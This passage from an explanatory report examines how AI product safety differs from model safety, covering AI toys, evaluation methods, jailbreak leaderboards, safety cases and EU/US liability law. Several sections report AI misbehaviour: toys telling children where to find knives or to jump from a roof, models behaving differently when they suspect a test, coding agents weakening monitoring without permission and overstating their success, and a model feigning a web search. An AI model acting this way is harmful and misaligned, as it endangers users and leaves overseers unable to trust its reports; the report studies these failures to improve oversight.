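### Products that keep people talking

Consumer AI companies may also benefit when people stay longer and come back, which would give them a reason to encourage attachment. Makers of workplace tools mostly lack that reason, because employers usually want their staff to finish tasks quickly. The states suing OpenAI allege that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency.

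This accusation predates the ChatGPT suits. The law firm Winston & Strawn summarizes a case in which a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son became addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He died by suicide less than a year after he started using it. Character.AI agreed to a settlement in January 2026, which leaves the allegations untested.

Attachment is harder to treat as an isolated fault in a companion app, because the app exists to provide something like friendship. A general assistant can stop calling itself a user's best friend and remain just as useful. Adding a helpline to a companion app doesn't change what draws people into long, emotional conversations, where models have tended to do worst.

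Developers can reduce this behavior when they choose to. Anthropic's reviewers found that in conversations about disordered eating, the 5.1 model was less likely than its predecessor to promise it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Anthropic considered this an improvement because it may encourage people to look for other support, though a company that measures success by hours of use might have seen it as a loss.

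### The teddy bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and published the results that November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They bought four toys, but one couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot marketed for ages 5 to 10; and a stuffed rocket from Curio, marketed for ages 3 to 12.

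Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. It also discussed sexual subjects at length and brought up ones the testers hadn't mentioned.

Kumma's widely cited step-by-step explanation of how to light a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral, not from OpenAI's GPT-4o. FoloToy let owners choose a different model through a web page, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented that answer by training GPT-4o better. A parent could also change the toy's safety by changing this setting, probably without realizing it.

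The other toys did better. Curio's rocket declined most of the questions about dangerous objects or told the child to ask an adult, although it did say to look for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, with the user's age set to 5, said where to find plastic bags and matches. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may have relied on an OpenAI model too. If so, the difference between the rocket and the bear came at least partly from what the toy companies added. The testers couldn't establish which models Curio and Miko used, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

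All three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, but Kumma produced its worst material in longer ones. Claude similarly does well on single messages about self-harm and worse in whole conversations. A child may talk to a favorite toy for hours, but a company that tries only a few questions before launch could easily miss the problem.

OpenAI's rules should have helped. It told the researchers that no one under 13 may use any of its models and that companies building on them must keep minors safe. It also said that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. But Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether toy companies had to use those tools, and they asked why OpenAI let other companies make products for an age group it considered too young for its own. The question is fair because OpenAI had kept young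 children out of its own app, where it controls the safeguards, but another company could still sell them a toy built on its models.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report and confirmed to NPR (2025) that it did so because the company had violated its policies. Suspension is a powerful safeguard outside the model because it affects every bear that uses OpenAI's models and requires nothing of parents. But OpenAI used it only after a consumer group had bought the toy, tested it and published the results. Any monitoring by OpenAI had apparently not led it to act sooner.

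FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, but the bear was back on sale by December. PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy improved the toy within a month, which shows that it could have made a much safer one from the start.

Other toys still gave bad answers. A tester for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, posed as a child and asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested "your roof or a window" and told the tester to be safe. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that another toy, Bondu, told a tester where to find unsafe objects and chemicals at home. Bondu said to ask a grown-up before touching things like sharp kitchen tools, but didn't treat the question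 as a possible sign of self-harm.

These tests show that such failures happen, but they don't measure how often. The testers were adults looking for problems, and the toys didn't always answer the same question in the same way. More than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China alone, so a handful of products can't represent the market.

### Who is exposed

A safeguard's failure rate is only half of the risk, because the number of harmful responses also depends on how many people have dangerous conversations:

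harmful conversations = users × share of users at risk × failure rate

Suppose a workplace assistant mishandles 40% of conversations about self-harm and a consumer app only 6%, as in Anthropic's two test setups. The consumer app would produce more mishandled conversations per user if its users were more than about seven times as likely to bring up the subject. That is quite possible, since people like Priya may avoid the subject with an assistant their employer can monitor. The consumer app can therefore have better safeguards and still account for most of the harm.

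ChatGPT's scale has the same effect. With 1.2 million people a week expressing suicidal thoughts or plans to ChatGPT, a 1% failure rate would mean 12,000 failures a week. A small companion app could be far less safe and still produce few lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits doesn't show which product is safer.

Consumers are also more likely to be alone when something goes wrong. A bank employee who gets a disturbing answer can show it to a colleague, and the bank can complain to a provider that wants to keep its contract. A consumer has to get the company's attention without that help. In May 2026 Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI over psychological harm from ChatGPT. According to Tech Observer, he alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. A child talking to an AI teddy bear can't be expected to recognize a dangerous answer, let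 alone complain about it.

Consumer groups, state attorneys general and courts partly fill this gap, but at very different speeds. PIRG's report got FoloToy suspended within days, while the Raine suit was still pending after 15 months. Public testing works quickly when outsiders can buy the product and reproduce the fault, but a private conversation that went on for months is much harder to reproduce.

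### The answer for each kind of harm

There is little evidence that consumer plans have weaker safeguards than business plans against harmful advice and poor responses to distress. The instructions in a developer's own app can make it considerably safer than the model alone. Protection is probably least reliable for consumers who use other companies' products, where safety depends on a firm they may never have heard of. Consumers still face more risk than employees, because more of them are vulnerable and fewer have anyone to step in.

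Children are the clearest exception. Some products have age limits, but these work only if the company can tell which users are children. Companies have also sold toys for young children that run on models that the model developers don't consider suitable for that age group. A business that gives its adult staff an assistant doesn't have this problem.

Consumers' data is less protected by default, though they can make up much of the difference themselves. Consumers are also at a disadvantage when they use agents, because they have to choose permissions that an administrator might set for an employee.

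A victim of misuse may not use AI at all, so their own subscription plan hardly matters. In January 2026, xAI limited image generation in its chatbot Grok to paying users after people had used it to make sexually explicit fakes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Requiring payment reduces the number of people who can make such images and may make those who do easier to trace. But subscribers can still make them, and the person pictured has no account setting that would help.

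## What must an evaluation test before a product can be called safe?

In September 2026, OpenAI revised the health scores in the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model because it had misconfigured the original tests. The correction didn't mean the model had become better or worse at answering health questions.

A test result applies to a specific configuration, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines as the exact system and conditions tested, not just the model's name. For a product, the configuration includes at least the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, customer's plan and test date. The date matters because a company can change the prompt or filters without renaming anything.

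The tester's choices also affect the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest amount tested. Scoring rules can matter even more. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success.

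### Three tests for three claims

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot won't help people break into hospital networks. It could test a helpful-only version of the model, with little or no training to refuse. It could test the trained model alone, without a system prompt or filters. Or it could test the finished chatbot as a customer gets it. The results in this table are invented.

| Test | Harmful requests that get useful help | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
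|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 70 of 100 | What an attacker could get if every safeguard failed | How often customers get such help |
| Trained model alone | 8 of 100 | How much protection comes with the weights | How safe any finished product is |
| Product as sold | 0 of 100 | How this plan handled these requests on this date | What would happen if a filter failed |

If the company publishes only the zero, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is holding back a very capable model. The difference matters if the filter breaks or someone steals the weights. If it publishes only the 70, readers will overestimate the danger from ordinary accounts.

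FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in July 2025 that companies should test models for dangerous abilities before adding safety measures, and then test whether the measures work. Most companies reported only one of these tests, according to the summary on FAR.AI's *News* page. FAR.AI also wanted government agencies to have access to models without the safety measures so they could run their own tests.

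A low score on the helpful-only test is the most reassuring result, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard. But it means little if the testers didn't try hard to get the model to perform well. OpenAI recommends giving the model the best tools and budget that a capable user would have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Product tests also need strong attackers, because conventional attacks can miss serious flaws. In one FAR.AI study, conventional attacks on a set of layered filters never succeeded, but a new attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios involving catastrophic harm.

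The product's settings have to be realistic too. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, lets the agents make decisions without human approval and doesn't use the products' stricter safety modes. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the risk at a company that requires approval for every important command.

Anthropic states in each section of its September system card which configuration it tested. It uses Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to show what the general public gets. For some risks, outside testers also receive helpful-only versions, which lack the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The card's statement that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" is easy to misread, because Mythos has had safety training and testing it is not the same as testing a helpful-only model.

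### Why scores from different companies rarely compare

Fable 5.1 did much better than other developers' models on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but the models ran under different conditions. Fable 5.1 ran without its protections against prompt injection, while the other models ran on public endpoints that may have included some. This probably favored the other models, so Fable 5.1's real lead could be larger. However, the fallback to an older Claude model also affected Fable 5.1's score. The benchmark is good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists these known attacks, but it doesn't measure how much safer one finished product is than another.

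Companies also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four developers had disclosed by late May 2026.

| Developer | Where it reported | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | 244-page system card | Results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | System card | One score for connectors, which link ChatGPT to other apps |
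| Google (Gemini 3) | Model card and a separate safety report | A claim of stronger resistance, without a figure |
| Meta (Llama) | Documentation for its separate security tools | Results for the tools on a public benchmark, not for a finished product |

OpenAI's score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, where higher is better. If this is the share of attacks that the system resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18-fold. That 3.7% would not be directly comparable with Anthropic's 31.5% for browser attacks without safeguards, because OpenAI tested attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's testers adapted theirs to the model and attacked it in a different setting.

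Under these conditions, a company that publishes an alarming number can look worse than one that publishes nothing. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any setting without a published figure as untested, which at least removes the advantage of not publishing.

All four companies have released newer products since that comparison. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated list of changes, so readers can see when a score changed and why. In late September, the company added an appendix about dots. Dots need their own tests because an agent that can use somebody's email and bank account can do damage that a model that only answers questions can't.

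### The FAR.AI leaderboard

An outsider can get comparable results by running the same attacks on every company's safeguards. FAR.AI did this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It sent several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The subjects were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, along with cyberattacks.

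Grok 4.5 did worst. An attack that worked in every area cost an estimated $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

That is a huge difference, but a well-funded criminal group could afford $14,000. FAR.AI based its main figures on an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. When experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, they found a universal jailbreak that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided.

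Together with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a company can't object that the standard is technically impossible to meet. Failing it is strong evidence of weak protection, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety because FAR.AI tested only some attacks and kept some of them private.

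FAR.AI's leaderboard lists models by name but ranks the whole set of safeguards, including filters and monitors. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the result came mostly from the training or the filters. The tests also didn't cover how well the chatbot responds to a teenager in distress, so a parent can't use the score to judge that.

There is still no agreed way to judge safeguards, even within a single subject. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, makes this point about biology and offers seven recommendations. FAR.AI's standard is a practical start because outsiders can apply it without waiting for the companies to agree.

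### When models behave differently in tests

Even a test of the right configuration can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, and some evidence supports this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this suspicion to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't.

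OpenAI found the opposite pattern in agents that encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score.

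An agent that thinks it is taking a coding test may ignore a warning in order to finish the task, while one that thinks it is taking a safety test may refuse work it could have done safely. Scores can be wrong in either direction, so a company can't correct them by subtracting a few points from each.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the newer model's release, they ran the same graders on its real conversations to check their predictions. They used about 1.3 million conversations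 from four releases.

The simulated conversations were much harder to recognize as tests than the conventional tests were. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

The method was also better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among prohibited kinds of content whose frequency changed by at least half, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is barely better than chance.

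Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as with the previous model, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers think the main reason was that the simulation's software was configured differently from the real product's.

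The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Enterprise, API and temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore give the most information about ordinary consumers and little about a bank's internal assistant or a toy that runs on the API. Strong privacy terms that protect a business's data also leave OpenAI with less evidence about how its models behave in business use.

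How often agents misbehave in real use also varies a lot. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions for Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so we can't tell what caused the gap. But a company that measured only one group could badly misjudge the other.

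Some failures appear only after people start using a model. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused its staff's access to a new model after incidents during long tasks. It then built tests from those incidents and found that models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in real use.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, somebody has to explain why all the evidence together justifies selling the product. Engineers in older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe for a specific use. British regulators first formally required one for the nuclear industry in 1965.

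A safety case for the Kumma teddy bear might have started with the claim that it was safe for young children to use alone. The bear's maker would then have needed to list the ways it could cause harm, explain what prevents each one, and provide tests of those protections. Test results for GPT-4o would not have been enough, because owners could switch the bear to a different company's model. The maker might have noticed this problem while writing the argument down, before a consumer group found it.

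In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehavior while a model is in training. These measures are important for containing a powerful model, but a convincing case that training is safe doesn't show that the finished chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old.

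Safety engineers have criticized the way AI researchers use safety cases. At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI), Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, objected that AI developers usually start a safety case only when the model is nearly ready for release, and then argue that the model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. By contrast, the argument that an aircraft is safe rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, as well as on test results.

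Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to start before training, with decisions such as whether to remove dangerous material from the data, and to continue until the company withdraws the system. Otherwise, they warn, it can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision already made. They also find gaps in the published arguments. One template, for example, uses test evidence to claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

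Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead of building safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That seems right, and a product whose filters change every few weeks especially needs a case that is kept up to date. But AI developers understand what happens inside a model far less well than aircraft engineers understand their parts, so AI safety cases will probably have to rely more on testing for now, even if developers make every earlier decision carefully.

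### When the product changes after the test

FAR.AI published its leaderboard on July 29, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5. Anthropic then narrowed the biology filter in August, so FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 applies only to the earlier version. The new filter may be just as hard to defeat, but the July test didn't cover it.

Anthropic announced both changes, but a company could loosen a filter without telling anyone, perhaps because customers had complained about refusals, and keep citing its old test results. The model would have the same name and weights, so even a careful customer might not notice.

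Williams and colleagues found signs that such changes matter. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next. They warn that these figures combine the effects of system prompt updates and other adjustments with those of changes in how people used ChatGPT. But the cause makes little difference to a user if the product has become less safe.

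Outside auditors would need a dated record of every change to the system prompt, filters, fallback model and tool permissions. Because attackers could use the full details, companies could publish only a version number and date for each change, and show the rest to auditors in confidence. Auditors should also be able to repeat a sample of tests from ordinary customer accounts, without telling the company which ones.

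They would also need access to the helpful-only model and the records of each test. OpenAI says METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, have been able to examine its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Records of that reasoning matter because they may show that a model suspected it was being tested. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) argues that if such a suspicion affected the model's behavior and nobody kept the evidence of it, the result describes only the test conditions.

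Good results can also be hard to interpret. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited OpenAI with sharing information about internal incidents and with not training the model to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they could have learned to avoid detection. An auditor therefore needs to know how a company reduced failures as well as how many remain.

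Real conversations are the hardest evidence for outsiders to get. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to certify a product. Their estimates of how often misbehavior would occur were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.8 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

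### A claim that someone can check

The claim "this model is safe" can't be tested because it doesn't specify a product, a user or a harm. Many organizations haven't worked out these details. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 support a much more precise claim:

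> Before its September 2026 launch, Claude Fable 5.1 responded inappropriately in about 6% of test conversations in which simulated consumers discussed suicide or self-harm. The test used the near-final system prompt for claude.ai but not Anthropic's real-time filters. Given the margin of error, the rate for such conversations could be as high as 13%. This claim expires after six months, or sooner if Anthropic changes the weights, the system prompt or the marking scheme.

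This claim specifies the configuration, users, harm, rate, uncertainty and expiry. The six-month limit is a judgment, and a product that changes often might need a shorter one. The claim is much less reassuring than "safe", but an auditor with the same prompt, conversations and marking scheme could repeat the test and show if the claim is wrong. To make a similar claim about the product as sold, Anthropic would have to turn on its other safeguards and check the result against real use.

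A lower failure rate takes more evidence to establish. As with the perfect score on child safety, a run of n independent conversations without a failure could be luck. Allowing a 5% chance of that gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate after no failures ≈ 3 ÷ n

A company would need about 300 conversations without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 100,000. The test conversations would also have to resemble real users' conversations. Even a million would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations, so companies also need tests designed to find rare, severe failures.

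For misuse, an average rate is less informative, because an attacker keeps looking until something works. A checkable claim should instead state how much effort the safeguards withstood. For example, a company could claim that FAR.AI's July 2026 toolkit found no universal jailbreak for its product at an estimated cost below $14,000. Whether $14,000 is enough depends on what the model could help an attacker do, which the helpful-only test is meant to measure.

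## Does the law regulate the model or the product?

The law regulates both, but mostly to prevent different harms. Rules for models are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a bioweapon, and apply to a few large developers. Rules for products deal more with harm to individuals, such as a child who gets a dangerous answer, and can apply to thousands of companies. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

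### Rules for models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document each model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

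These duties have applied since August 2025. EU lawmakers delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, still took on its full enforcement role on August 2, as ComplexDiscovery (2026) had expected.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how developers can meet the duties. Its safety chapter lists both training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs, so a developer can partly satisfy a rule about models by adding safeguards outside the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, notes that such codes don't create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing one doesn't settle whether a developer has complied.

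California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. As enacted, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

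These laws do not count a chatbot's bad response to one suicidal teenager as a catastrophe. The thresholds also have the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized in 2024, since the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor predictor of how people will use it. Still, lawmakers need a way to exempt small developers, and training computation is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

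### Rules for products

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended use, so the same model could be part of a high-risk hiring tool and an ordinary recipe app. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the sensitive areas. Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout each system's life, keep logs, and make human oversight possible.

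Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices. Technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. A system already on the market by the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. It isn't clear whether switching to a newer model would count as a significant change.

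The Act's transparency rules cover many more products. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text, though products already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

On the same day, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The EU lists refusal training, prompt design, filters and abuse detection among the possible steps, so a provider can choose where to put the safeguards as long as the whole system reliably prevents the images. This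 approach seems sensible, because lawmakers don't have to guess where in the product safeguards will work best.

In the United States, states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services. For users they know are minors, operators must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the users at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. Neither law depends on who trained the model, so a company that rents one has the same duties as the company that made it.

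### A tutoring app with a missing filter

Suppose a six-person company in Lisbon sells a math tutoring app for pupils aged 11 to 16. The app uses a large developer's model through the API, with a system prompt that tells it to give hints and stay on the subject. The company hasn't added a filter for signs of self-harm. A 13-year-old pupil, Tomás, writes that he doesn't want to be alive anymore, and the app tells him to concentrate on the next equation.

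The AI Act divides responsibility among three roles. The large developer is the model provider. The Lisbon company has never trained a model, but it is the system provider because it sells the finished app under its own name. A school that uses the app is the deployer, a term the industry usually uses more broadly. Parents who buy the app for use at home have no duties under the Act.

The developer has to explain the model's limits, arguably including a known tendency to respond badly to users in distress without extra instructions. But the Act doesn't generally require the developer to supply a self-harm filter for every app built on its model.

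The Lisbon company's duties depend on what the app is for. If it only helps families with homework, it is probably not high-risk, and the Act requires the company to tell pupils that the tutor is an AI but does not require the filter. If schools use the app to grade pupils and decide what they study next, it probably is high-risk. From December 2027 the company would then have to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers to pupils' health, and it would struggle to justify not protecting a child in Tomás's position. The stricter rules would apply because of the grading, even though Tomás is in the same danger either way.

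| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it require the missing filter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Developer | No, but the developer must explain the model's limits |
| AI Act, transparency | Lisbon company | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Lisbon company | Probably some equivalent protection, if schools use the app for grading |
| AI Act, deployer rules (from December 2027) | School | No, but the school must follow the instructions and oversee the app's use |
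| California's companion chatbot law, if the company sells there | Lisbon company | It requires a procedure for self-harm, but only if the tutor counts as a companion |
| EU product liability | Lisbon company, perhaps also the developer | Not in advance, but a court could treat its absence as a defect |

The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority usually supervises a small company's app. An investigator looking into what happened to Tomás might therefore need records from two companies that answer to different regulators. If the developer sold its own tutor, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tutor.

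The July changes try to make companies cooperate. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must have a written agreement on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. When another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also explain the system's known weaknesses and allow testing. Companies that don't cooperate can be fined. But the original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large company could put that statement in its terms, and a small customer that ignored it would then have to meet all the duties without the large company's help.

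### Liability in the EU

Regulation sets duties in advance, whereas liability determines who pays after someone is harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from their defective products even if the manufacturers weren't careless. Covington (2025), a law firm, notes that the directive explicitly covers AI and other software, and that people can be compensated for psychological harm.

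The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The original text gave December 9, which is still the deadline for countries to adopt national laws. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the other five, including Portugal, had made no known public progress. People normally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Tomás's family may have to rely on Portugal's older law until the country adopts a new one.

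Under the new rules, a court would ask whether the app was as safe as people were entitled to expect, given that its users are children. The missing filter would be strong evidence of a defect. The family would still have to show that the defect caused an injury the law recognizes, which may be difficult if Tomás was already ill. If the technology makes defect or causation excessively hard to prove, the court can presume either one, and the company can try to disprove it. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence in a form people can understand.

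Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid this liability, as Reed Smith explains, and failing to provide security updates can be a defect. In some countries, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Germany plans to keep this defense, while Finland doesn't allow it. The defense would probably fail in this case anyway, since Anthropic and others have published evidence that models can respond badly to distress in long conversations.

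The family might also be able to sue the developer, because the directive covers makers of defective components. The developer would presumably reply that its model worked as described and that the defect was the missing filter. If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other, but their contract may limit how much, because the ban on escaping liability protects Tomás but not the six people in Lisbon.

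### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American courts have usually been reluctant to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. This matters because under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her central holding, that the Character.AI app is a product insofar as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, so a model's supplier could also be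 held responsible.

This distinction works well for safeguards outside the model. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, whereas a cruel sentence from a chatbot looks more like expression. But a filter exists to stop certain sentences, so a company could argue that a claim about a missing filter is a complaint about what the chatbot said. The ruling doesn't fully resolve this.

The case ended before a jury could decide the claims. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 it dismissed the suit after the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune reported that the settlement covered several families and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The order therefore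 remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow.

Courts elsewhere may decide differently. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the court did not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. So families can win without proving that an app is a product, though they then have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

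California has grouped the cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The name doesn't mean that a judge has decided whether ChatGPT is a product, since the National Law Review reports that the claims include both strict liability and negligence. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

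AI companies may also have less protection than social media companies did. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own replies. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots.

The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like *Garcia* may give families false hope about how such cases will end. But he also says that lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. That seems unlikely for the largest companies, which can afford to settle, but a single large judgment could easily bankrupt the Lisbon company.

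### Who answers for the data?

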